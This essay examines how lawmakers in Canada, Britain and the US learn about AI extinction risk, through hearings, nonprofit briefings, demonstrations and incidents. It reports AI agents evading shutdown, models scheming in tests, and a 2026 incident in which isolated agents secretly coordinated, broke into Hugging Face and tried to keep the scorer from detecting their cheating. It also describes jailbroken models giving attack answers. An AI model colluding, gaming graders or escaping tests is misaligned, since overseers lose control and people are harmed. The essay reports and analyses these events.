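Geoffrey Hinton gave evidence to Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (2026) on 26 February 2026. He had ten minutes for his statement, twice the usual time in the House of Commons. He spent about two of them on risks and the rest on how AI works, telling the senators, "I imagine many of you don't really understand what it is."

Hinton explained that early AI researchers thought understanding a sentence meant translating it into logical symbols. A language model instead gives each word thousands of features, such as having whiskers and being a pet for "cat". The model adjusts these features until the words in a sentence fit together. Hinton compared words to LEGO blocks with flexible shapes, and with hands that have to fit into one another's gloves. He believes people understand language in much the same way. If so, he said,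 companies are creating "alien beings" that really understand. He added that most experts expect them to become more intelligent than people within 20 years.

Senator Paulette Senior said she could follow "maybe half" of Hinton's statement and felt "pretty good" about it. Even a senator who followed all of it would have heard only part of the argument. Hinton explained why he thinks AI can become very intelligent. He also said that governments urgently need research on how to stop such systems from wanting to take control, but he did not explain why they would want control. Russell explained this in his written testimony with two steps that Hinton left out, about unintended aims and resistance to correction.

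In a well-prepared first question, Senator Sharon Burey cited MIRI's view that extinction is the default outcome of superintelligence, and asked whether the leading companies were trying to build it, what success would mean for Canadians and what legislators should do. Each senator had four minutes for both questions and answers. Hinton spent most of his answer on unemployment, also talked about engineered viruses and election interference, and never got to superintelligence.

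Senator Katherine Hay later asked Hinton how the government might legislate for the "maternal instincts" he wants AI to have. He replied that nobody knew whether this was possible and that perhaps 1% of AI researchers, or fewer, were working on the existential threat. He said the government could push for more research. When the chair, Rosemary Moodie, asked what Canada was doing about that threat, Hinton again recommended funding research. He said "I think we're toast" if nobody finds a solution before AI becomes more intelligent than people.

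Senator Gigi Osler asked Geoffrey Hinton what he would do as a Canadian parliamentarian. Hinton called himself "a complete amateur at policy" and suggested testing chatbots before release and planning for unemployment. His reputation makes him a very persuasive witness on whether to worry, but not an expert on drafting laws. He was more helpful when Senator Victor Boudreau asked about international cooperation. Hinton said governments would only pretend to cooperate on stopping cyberattacks, because they carry them out against each other. But he said no government wants AI to take over, so any country that learned how to prevent it would tell the others.

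The witnesses who followed Hinton told the senators about different dangers. Tessari L'Allié described AI agents that had stolen passwords and evaded shutdowns. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who had led a team at Anthropic that tested its AI for hidden agendas, agreed that rapid loss of control was a risk. He spent most of his time on a slower one, in which AI replaces human workers and governments then have less reason to respond to their citizens. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability at Berkeley, talked about wrong medical diagnoses and people unfairly refused benefits, and said there was "nothing hypothetical to consider here."

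Hay, who joked that "I can barely spell AI some days", used her turn to ask about American access to Canadian data. She had asked government officials the same question the day before and Hinton a similar one that morning. Members often come to a hearing with their own subject, and they may stick to it even after hearing a striking warning about something else.

### What the committees kept

In June 2026 the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology published an interim report based on six meetings, 29 witnesses and 28 written submissions. The report's first list of risks has five points, including slow adoption of AI and dependence on foreign technology. The last point is that many experts, including inventors of critical AI technologies, told the committee that advanced AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". The chapter on social impacts also includes this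 threat among its worst-case scenarios.

The committee's report includes little of the reasoning from the hearings. In a section on regulation, it notes that many AI tools have advanced beyond their developers' understanding, but treats this as an obstacle to regulating them and assessing their risks, and does not connect it to loss of control. The committee also quotes Hinton's statement that "We have no idea whether we can stay in control", but omits his later remarks in the transcript that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first and that research on preventing AI from wanting control was urgently needed.

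None of the committee's seven recommendations mentions extinction, superintelligence or research on controlling advanced AI, although Hinton had asked for such research several times. The committee does recommend research on inclusive AI and on the future of work. Its fifth recommendation would help with some catastrophic risks, because it calls for an independent regulator, rigorous testing before release and a precautionary approach. But testing before release would come too late if a system caused harm while its developer was still training it or using it internally.

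The committee lists emergency preparedness and international cooperation on the threat of superintelligence among its priorities for future work. It also hopes to hear more about AI's positive uses. Its final report is due by 31 December 2026.

A committee's remit probably affects which evidence it uses in its report. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and asked him to help members look into the future. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee says it focuses on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. These are natural subjects for a human rights committee. Human extinction would violate everyone's right to life, but it is unlike the cases such a committee usually handles.

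The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The chapter on gaps in regulation has sections on legal powers to access models, controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, and a "power to stop". These measures would apply before a product reaches the public, when the tests the Canadian senators proposed might not yet have begun.

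## What happens when nonprofits brief lawmakers on extinction risk?

A campaigner who secures a private meeting can spend 45 minutes with one lawmaker on one subject, while a committee witness gets five or ten minutes and then answers whatever members ask. Briefings can also lead to hearings. Andrea, who founded and runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to ban the development of superintelligence, says its work led to the hearings at which Canadian MPs questioned Leahy, Krueger and MIRI's chief executive (Andrea, 2026). Most of the public evidence about these briefings comes from the people who give them, because ControlAI has published detailed accounts of its method and regular counts of its results.

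### From a cold email to a signature

After a slow start with parliamentarians already interested in AI, the adviser García Martínez turned to cold emails, and more people agreed to meet than expected. García Martínez kept writing to people who didn't reply, reasoning that success depends largely on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some were grateful for the reminder.

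Two ControlAI staff usually attended each meeting. They showed the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories before making their own arguments. Some parliamentarians objected that company heads talk up the danger to attract investment. The staff replied that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is good evidence that the people giving the warning are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

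García Martínez found that some parliamentarians assumed an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. To someone who believes that, a story about an AI resisting shutdown sounds like a bug or sabotage. The advisers therefore explained how developers train AI before discussing loss of control. They also corrected the idea that a system must be conscious or evil to deceive people. As evidence, they used a newspaper article and the Apollo Research experiment it covered, which had found that leading models could scheme against their developers in tests.

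Another argument was that AI developers should have to prove their systems are safe, as other dangerous industries must. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must complete trials before they sell a medicine. García Martínez notes that an opponent could answer that the rules in other industries are too strict or that AI is not comparable. A parliamentarian could also easily miss that a strict requirement to prove safety might amount to a ban on the most capable systems, because computer scientists cannot yet offer that kind of assurance about them.

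Parliamentarians want to know whether their constituents care. ControlAI showed them a poll it had run with YouGov, in which 79% of respondents supported a UK AI regulator. It also showed them press articles, which the parliamentarians often asked to keep. The advisers tried to give them a few phrases they could repeat, since anyone who signs a public statement will have to explain why. At the end, the advisers asked them to sign the statement and to name a colleague who might be interested.

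García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of the pitch constant and experimenting with the rest. Staffers are a good audience for experiments because they admit what they haven't understood. A parliamentarian's party affected how meetings went less than expected. Their background, such as technical training or earlier work on regulation, mattered more.

### Counting the results

Most of the figures come from ControlAI itself. García Martínez published the first in May 2025 and an update in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Later totals appear on ControlAI's website, and *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) gives those for Canada, where one staff member does the briefings. The fullest assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to the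 Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

| Date | People briefed | Public supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians | About 1 in 3 of those briefed | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | – | Over 100 in the UK | ControlAI |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers, plus 90 or more US congressional offices | Over 110 in the UK; about 1 in 2 of those briefed | Andrea |
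| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 UK meetings | 125 in the UK | lgonza |
| August 2026 | Over 400 lawmakers in four countries | Over 125 in the UK, over 30 in Canada | ControlAI's website |
| November 2026 | Over 135 lawmakers in Canada | Over 40 in Canada | Ishual |

The Canadian figure is remarkable for one person, since the two houses of Parliament have only about 430 members. The American figure is less impressive than it looks because, according to lgonza, by May 2026 ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and had talked only to staff in most of the 90 offices.

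The British total hardly changed between May and August 2026, possibly because ControlAI had moved on to a stronger request. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The share of briefed parliamentarians who signed rose from a third to about half. The pitch may have improved, a longer list of supporters may have reassured later signatories, or some parliamentarians may have taken months to decide. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

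The figures also don't quite add up. lgonza puts the signing rate at 48.5%, excluding anyone who already supported the campaign before a meeting or signed without one. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different people who did not yet support the campaign, only about 78 of them would have signed. The other 47 of the 125 signatories, more than a third, would have signed before a briefing or without one. lgonza nevertheless attributes all 125 signatures to the meetings. Some supporters may therefore have heard much less of the argument than the totals suggest.

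A campaign's success rate depends on whether it is measured against the lawmakers briefed or the lawmakers contacted. Suppose ControlAI contacts 1,000 lawmakers, 140 accept a meeting and 70 of those sign. It has persuaded 50% of the people it briefed and 7% of the people it contacted. The 860 who didn't accept would probably sign at a lower rate than those who did, because people who make time for a briefing on extinction are likely to be more open to the idea. About 46 of the 125 actual signatories were MPs, which happens to be about 7% of the House of Commons as well.

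ControlAI also did not measure the views of similar parliamentarians it hadn't briefed, who were reading the same news about AI. The signatures must be largely due to the campaign, because without it there would have been no statement to sign, but the beliefs behind them could have come from somewhere else. ControlAI could find out more by inviting parliamentarians in random order and asking everyone the same questions before the later meetings.

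lgonza instead compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. It recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership. But all 87 of those were MPs, while ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The post also credits the People's Pledge with far more resources, yet its own table gives that campaign four to six staff and ControlAI nine to fifteen.

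ControlAI started from a weaker position than the People's Pledge, which had well-connected founders and a cause that most voters already supported. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and hardly any lawmaker anywhere had publicly acknowledged extinction risk from AI. The fact that it recruited dozens of MPs is more surprising than how fast it did so.

### What a signature shows

The four-sentence British statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for its contribution to growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

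A signatory therefore only has to believe that eminent people have said AI could cause extinction, not that it could. Before the campaign began, staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, but it probably helped that the statement uses the word only to report what others think. A Labour MP could sign because the party had promised regulation, and a Conservative because the statement mentions national security.

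A signature is good evidence of awareness, one of the four levels of knowledge. It is also some evidence of judgement, because a politician who signs a warning presumably doesn't think it's absurd, but it is weak evidence of understanding. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it could threaten humanity's existence. Her statement accurately summarises who is worried, but it doesn't explain why such a system might escape control. Berger also wants large investment in British AI, so supporters of the campaign don't necessarily want less AI.

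A sceptical commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an early 2026 post by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, tested the signatures. The commenter counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time, picked five at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres. The commenter also found another motion on AI signed by 33 MPs, and concluded that collecting 35 signatures was not very hard.

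Five people are too few for a reliable estimate, and an internet search misses private conversations. But the result fits ControlAI's own record. By May 2026, lgonza had counted 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings, fewer than one for every six signatories.

Some parliamentarians learn about the risk but don't know what to do next. One interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" According to ControlAI, the adviser now brings up practical next steps earlier in the meeting. An MP can put a written question to a minister the same week, but first needs to know that this would be useful.

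### Meetings in Washington in 2023

Orpheus and hath write that Orpheus's 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in 2023 also began with cold emails, including a short one sent to many technology policy staffers at once. Orpheus offered to answer basic questions, spoke about global security risks and described some ideas for a licensing system. After the extinction statement came out, Orpheus cited it too.

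The staffers were more open to the subject than Orpheus had expected. Few dismissed extinction as science fiction, and some said they were already worried about AI like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But they rarely planned to do anything about it. They were glad someone else was working on the problem and didn't expect their own member of Congress to take it up. About one office in ten was considering AI legislation.

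Many staffers asked whether Orpheus had a draft bill. Orpheus had helped write a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation, and later wished it had a short text written like a law and a one-page summary. The request makes sense because these offices have so little time. A staffer can show a draft bill to a legislative director the same afternoon, but a long paper first has to be turned into a proposal.

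Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help pass legislation, or 6 to 8% of the meetings. This isn't directly comparable to the half of British parliamentarians who sign after a briefing, since most of those signatories might not meet Orpheus's standard either. Two staffers, or perhaps a few more, also introduced Orpheus to members of Congress, and others sent drafts their offices were working on. Orpheus thought most of the benefit of the trip came from finding these few allies.

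Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of dangers, and later regretted not emphasizing it more. Reflecting on the dialogue afterward, Orpheus explained that the emphasis matters because Washington usually responds to a dangerous technology by making sure the United States develops it first. That works if the main danger is a rival with a better weapon, but not if the developer can't control the weapon either. A staffer who has heard only that AI is a national security issue may therefore conclude that America should build it faster.

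Campaigners can now supply draft bills when lawmakers ask for them. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) reports that several nonprofits had written competing texts by November 2026, including a draft from ControlAI and a treaty from MIRI. A staffer who receives two of these texts has to choose between a ban and a slower pace, which requires a better understanding of the risk than staffers needed in 2023.

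### An audience surveyed before and after

Neither ControlAI nor Orpheus measured what people believed before a meeting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did, but it studied members of the public, not lawmakers, at an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about a book he co-wrote, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. The event lasted about an hour, slightly longer than a ControlAI briefing.

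About 180 people came, and 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers moved most:

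| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Most parliamentarians García Martínez met presumably belong in the first two rows, so a briefing might well change their estimates. The expert row is weak evidence, because only two people in it changed their answer.

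Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in both confidence and risk estimates as a sign that people had gained clarity. Both could equally have risen because a fluent speaker was addressing people who knew little about the subject. The survey did not test whether anyone could explain the argument, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

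The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their typical estimate of the risk beforehand was about 50%, compared with a median of 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. They filled in the second survey immediately afterwards, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody asked them again a month later. A lawmaker probably feels more pressure, because a ControlAI adviser asks for a signature in person and no moderator raises counterarguments.

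There was no comparison group here either, but measuring before and after is still better than counting signatures. Asking a lawmaker the same question at the start and end of a briefing would take two minutes, although few politicians would want a campaign group to keep their answers.

### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to start by telling lawmakers that AI could cause human extinction or to start with harms people already recognise. When Orpheus was planning the Washington meetings, a fairly prominent person in AI policy advised against holding them. Orpheus found that the culture there discouraged people from saying directly what they believed. Orpheus accepted that some insiders would lose influence if they were completely frank, but thought the pressure to hold back went much too far.

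*The spectre haunting the AI safety community* makes the strongest case for leading with extinction. Its author argues that the main obstacle is that most lawmakers have never heard the warning, and that they care once they hear it because everyone wants to stay alive. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not take extinction seriously, and some had recommended that it focus on "current issues" instead. The author considers this advice refuted by the more than one hundred signatures gathered since.

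The other reason is honesty, because in the author's view an organisation that fears extinction but talks to lawmakers about something else is misleading them. García Martínez gives similar advice. The second briefing post adds the practical point that lawmakers compare what they are told, so an adviser who tells each party something different will lose their trust.

ControlAI's earlier campaigns included one against deepfakes, and *The spectre* says it was hard to tell what those campaigns had achieved. In the comments, a critic accused the group of exaggerating the danger of deepfakes because it really wanted to slow AI down. The author rejected the accusation, but any group that campaigns on a harm other than the one it fears most can expect to face it.

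By ControlAI's own numbers, about half of the parliamentarians it briefs don't sign, which is some evidence against the claim that persuasion is easy. Those who don't sign presumably want to survive too, but people can want that without believing that AI threatens their survival. Another commenter said that signing a vague statement may require only attention and information, whereas lawmakers have to accept the argument behind it to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

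In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder who is new to AI safety argues against opening with extinction. The main evidence is a randomised trial from March 2026, in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The founder also points out that the largest protest by PauseAI, a campaign group concerned with extinction, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weaker evidence, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest.

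The founder thinks immediate harms can also lead to broad laws. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father's campaign about harmful material on Instagram helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than that material. A law on AI companions for children might broaden in the same way, or it might cover only consumer products and not the training of frontier models inside a company, where loss of control could begin.

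Critics of the AI industry have a different objection to leading with extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes how Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence shows that warnings about a frightening but distant danger can coexist with lenient rules for the present, but not that the warning caused the leniency. ControlAI's statement also calls for binding rules.

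The two camps differ more in tone than in substance. The founder is writing mainly about how to mobilise the public, and accepts that ControlAI used the extinction argument successfully with parliamentarians. The founder also cites experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, in which reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms, so there is little support there for the fear that one concern displaces the other. The evidence favours candour about extinction risk in private briefings, at least insofar as politicians are willing to listen, and a focus on more immediate harms in campaigns aimed at voters.

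The disagreement returns over remedies. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Americans had turned against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Many of them want to stop new data centres. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they would not remove the risk of extinction. A lawmaker could therefore find that constituents and a nonprofit, both worried about AI, want different laws.

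### Guides and volunteers

Some nonprofits give staffers practical information without making the argument about extinction. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a two-page "cheat sheet" on congressional committees. It lists each committee's leaders, the agencies it oversees and recent AI bills. One of these, advanced by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, covers export licences for dangerous AI systems, including those that could evade human oversight by deception. The guide doesn't explain why a system might do that. It helps with readiness to act, the level that surveys of lawmakers have neglected and that most briefings reach last.

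Volunteers also contact lawmakers. The Torchbearer Community trains people with no advocacy experience to use ControlAI's method, and ControlAI's website helps people write to their representatives. British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026. lgonza estimates that these emails alone persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to sign, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. An email is much less effective than a meeting, but it costs the campaign almost nothing and may make a parliamentarian more willing to meet.

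### Advocacy or research

Donors who pay for briefings could fund other work instead. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Much of this spending produced experts for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigners now also pay for videos aimed at the public. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views.

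García Martínez wants more of the money to go to advocates, but doesn't claim to know the right ratio of researchers to advocates. The second briefing post cites an estimate that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and argues that British politicians have no time to look for technical papers and work out what they mean. *The spectre* goes much further and treats much technical safety work, including tests of AI models, as a way of avoiding an uncomfortable conversation with politicians.

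But advocates depend on that research. García Martínez uses Apollo Research's experiment in briefings, and the sceptical commenter noticed that Ben Lake's speech on superintelligence relied heavily on Apollo's results. Without such tests, an adviser would have little to offer a parliamentarian beyond the opinions of famous people. But research is of little use to lawmakers if nobody explains it to them, so a donor needs to know whether research or advocacy is scarcer at the moment. If the three-to-one estimate is roughly right, advocacy is probably scarcer, but a staff ratio doesn't show what one more researcher or advocate would achieve.

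lgonza concludes that more funding for ControlAI's briefings would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The post gives no budget, so nobody can work out the cost per signature from it. It reports about 31 signatures a year for each of the three advisers who brief parliamentarians. If the whole staff of nine to fifteen counts, the figure falls to between six and ten. That is too harsh, because some of them worked on other countries or on the media, but the advisers also relied on colleagues who wrote the materials and ran the organisation.

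A donor would also need to know how much a signature helps change policy, and lgonza acknowledges that signatures are not themselves policy. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, needed signatures from 412 MPs, about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of over 100 organisations before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

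## Do demonstrations, incidents and private sessions change lawmakers' minds?

A ControlAI briefing gives lawmakers an argument and a list of names but doesn't show them an AI system in action. In 2026, members of the US Congress had several chances to see one, and they also had to react to incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations. Most of what they saw concerned terrorism or hacking, so they had to add several steps of their own reasoning to reach a conclusion about extinction.

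### Why watching may work better than listening

Many lawmakers know AI mainly as a mediocre writing aid. The staffer who told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes had presumably tried it. Someone with that experience can follow every step of Russell's argument and still not believe it, because the argument is about a very competent machine and the AI they have used can't summarise a bill. A live demonstration can remove that doubt in minutes. It also requires less trust in the adviser, since members can type in a question themselves and read the answer.

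That account of persuasion is plausible but untested, and demonstrations also have weaknesses. The host chooses the system and the task, so members see that something is possible but not how often it would happen elsewhere. They also usually can't check the output. A model may produce a confident plan for an attack that would fail, or a plan that anyone could have found with a search engine.

### Spring 2026 in the House

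On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes what eight members said on topics including fake pornography, the war with Iran and chatbots that handle government data. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Several members were worried by the news about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability.

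Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Crane had evidently heard the claim and wanted help judging it, but Atkinson's quoted answer doesn't include his reasons.

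Six days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and a Department of Homeland Security terrorism research centre invited all House members to a closed demonstration where they could try "jailbroken" AI models, whose safeguards had been removed. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Gabe Evans of Colorado said that models without safeguards had answered questions about building a nuclear bomb. He didn't say whether the answers were correct, and few members of Congress could have judged that themselves.

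Nickel quotes four members, all Republicans and all alarmed. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said the tools were easy to get. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* that he also said Congress was "light years behind". August Pfluger of Texas wanted guardrails. The members drew reasonable lessons about misuse, but the session provided little evidence about loss of control.

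The same week, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models' hacking abilities. Garbarino told Axios that such meetings help ensure "Congress is asking the right questions". They may help, but companies that explain a risk to their future regulators also influence which questions those regulators think are the right ones.

On 13 May Anthropic showed committee members Mythos finding flaws in software. An aide told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026) that this was one of the first live demonstrations for Congress, and that it "reinforced the urgency" of getting the best American models to federal agencies. Another person in the room told CyberScoop (*Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*) that members of both parties focused on keeping America's lead in computing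 power. After watching a dangerous ability, they concluded that the government should have more of it, sooner. That conclusion makes sense if the danger is a Chinese hacker, but not if it is loss of control, as Orpheus pointed out after the 2023 meetings.

The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, couldn't attend. Neither could Ogles or Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee. Ramirez's office said staff would brief her on the demonstration, which is useful, but she wouldn't see it herself.

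### The July break-in and the bills that followed

The year's most influential demonstration for Congress was an unplanned incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", DW reported.

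Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a second bill, from a bipartisan group of six other House members, that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, although it looks like a very fast response to that disclosure. Senator Mark Warner had also proposed government testing of powerful models before OpenAI's announcement. In June, Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). These lawmakers were already convinced that something had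 to be done, and the incident gave them a better argument and an audience.

The Kill Switch Act also fits the incident less well than its timing suggests. It would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a model after certain events, including a "loss-of-control scenario". But the definitions cover only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test when the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill's text doesn't settle the point. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu and Moran nevertheless presented the bill as a response to the problems the incident had caused. In the same announcement, Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, supported the bill but said more work was needed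 on the risk of extinction.

Lawmakers also had to form their views before the facts were known. On 14 August, Lieu (2026) wrote in *AI is already too powerful* that the model had broken out to find the answer key to its test. Lieu has a computer science degree, and this was the usual explanation at the time. By the end of the month, an outside investigation had reached a different explanation. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They already had a way to get the answers. Most were looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could keep it from detecting their cheating.

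That is more worrying than a stolen answer key for people concerned about loss of control, because it involves cooperation and deception. A lawmaker who had read only the July headlines would not have learned about either.

Some members did ask for details. Ogles and Ramirez, who had both missed the Mythos demonstration, wrote to Altman on 3 August to request a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later Sanders (2026), the Vermont senator, told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were losing control of AI, "with potentially cataclysmic results". His letter cited both the July break-in, which was a failure of control, and a misuse risk, the news that AI had designed new viruses that "in the wrong hands" might kill tens of millions.

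### Two researchers and a closed session

In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and said that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that, in response, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington "needs to wake up", and Representative Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker for a special session on AI.

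Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill, and people close to the talks said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason (LaCasse 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Cruz already saw "very real downside risks" in AI when he spoke to Raw Story in the spring (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*), but his top priority was overriding state AI laws. By September he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk, though he still wanted to override the state laws.

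It is surprising that a resignation had this effect, because Coxon and Hubinger gave only their opinions, much as the signatories did in 2023, and no demonstration. The summer's incidents may have made the old warning easier to believe. More ordinary factors could also explain the effect. OpenAI was emailing congressional offices that same week to ask for a federal safety law, and the midterm elections were two months away.

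Other leaders didn't change their minds. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering innovation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports both remarks. Congress lacked consensus on AI risk, despite the warnings (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

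Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that the plan was for one hour with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, and nobody from an AI company. On 19 September, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported Tegmark's view that concern was finally breaking through in Washington after a bipartisan Senate briefing. Press reports don't make clear which senators came, and Tegmark is not the best judge of the effect because he was one of the speakers.

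One advantage over earlier sessions was that senators could ask Cotra, who had studied the July incident, what the agents did. But all three speakers at the 2026 briefing were worried about AI risk, so a senator who wanted to hear the opposing case would have had to look elsewhere. By contrast, the speakers at the Senate's closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023 included Omaar (2023), an analyst at Atkinson's think tank.

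The most visible development after the briefing came on 23 September, when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill is not evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind, because they had announced it on 3 September, before both the briefing and Coxon's resignation (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

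### From a break-in to extinction

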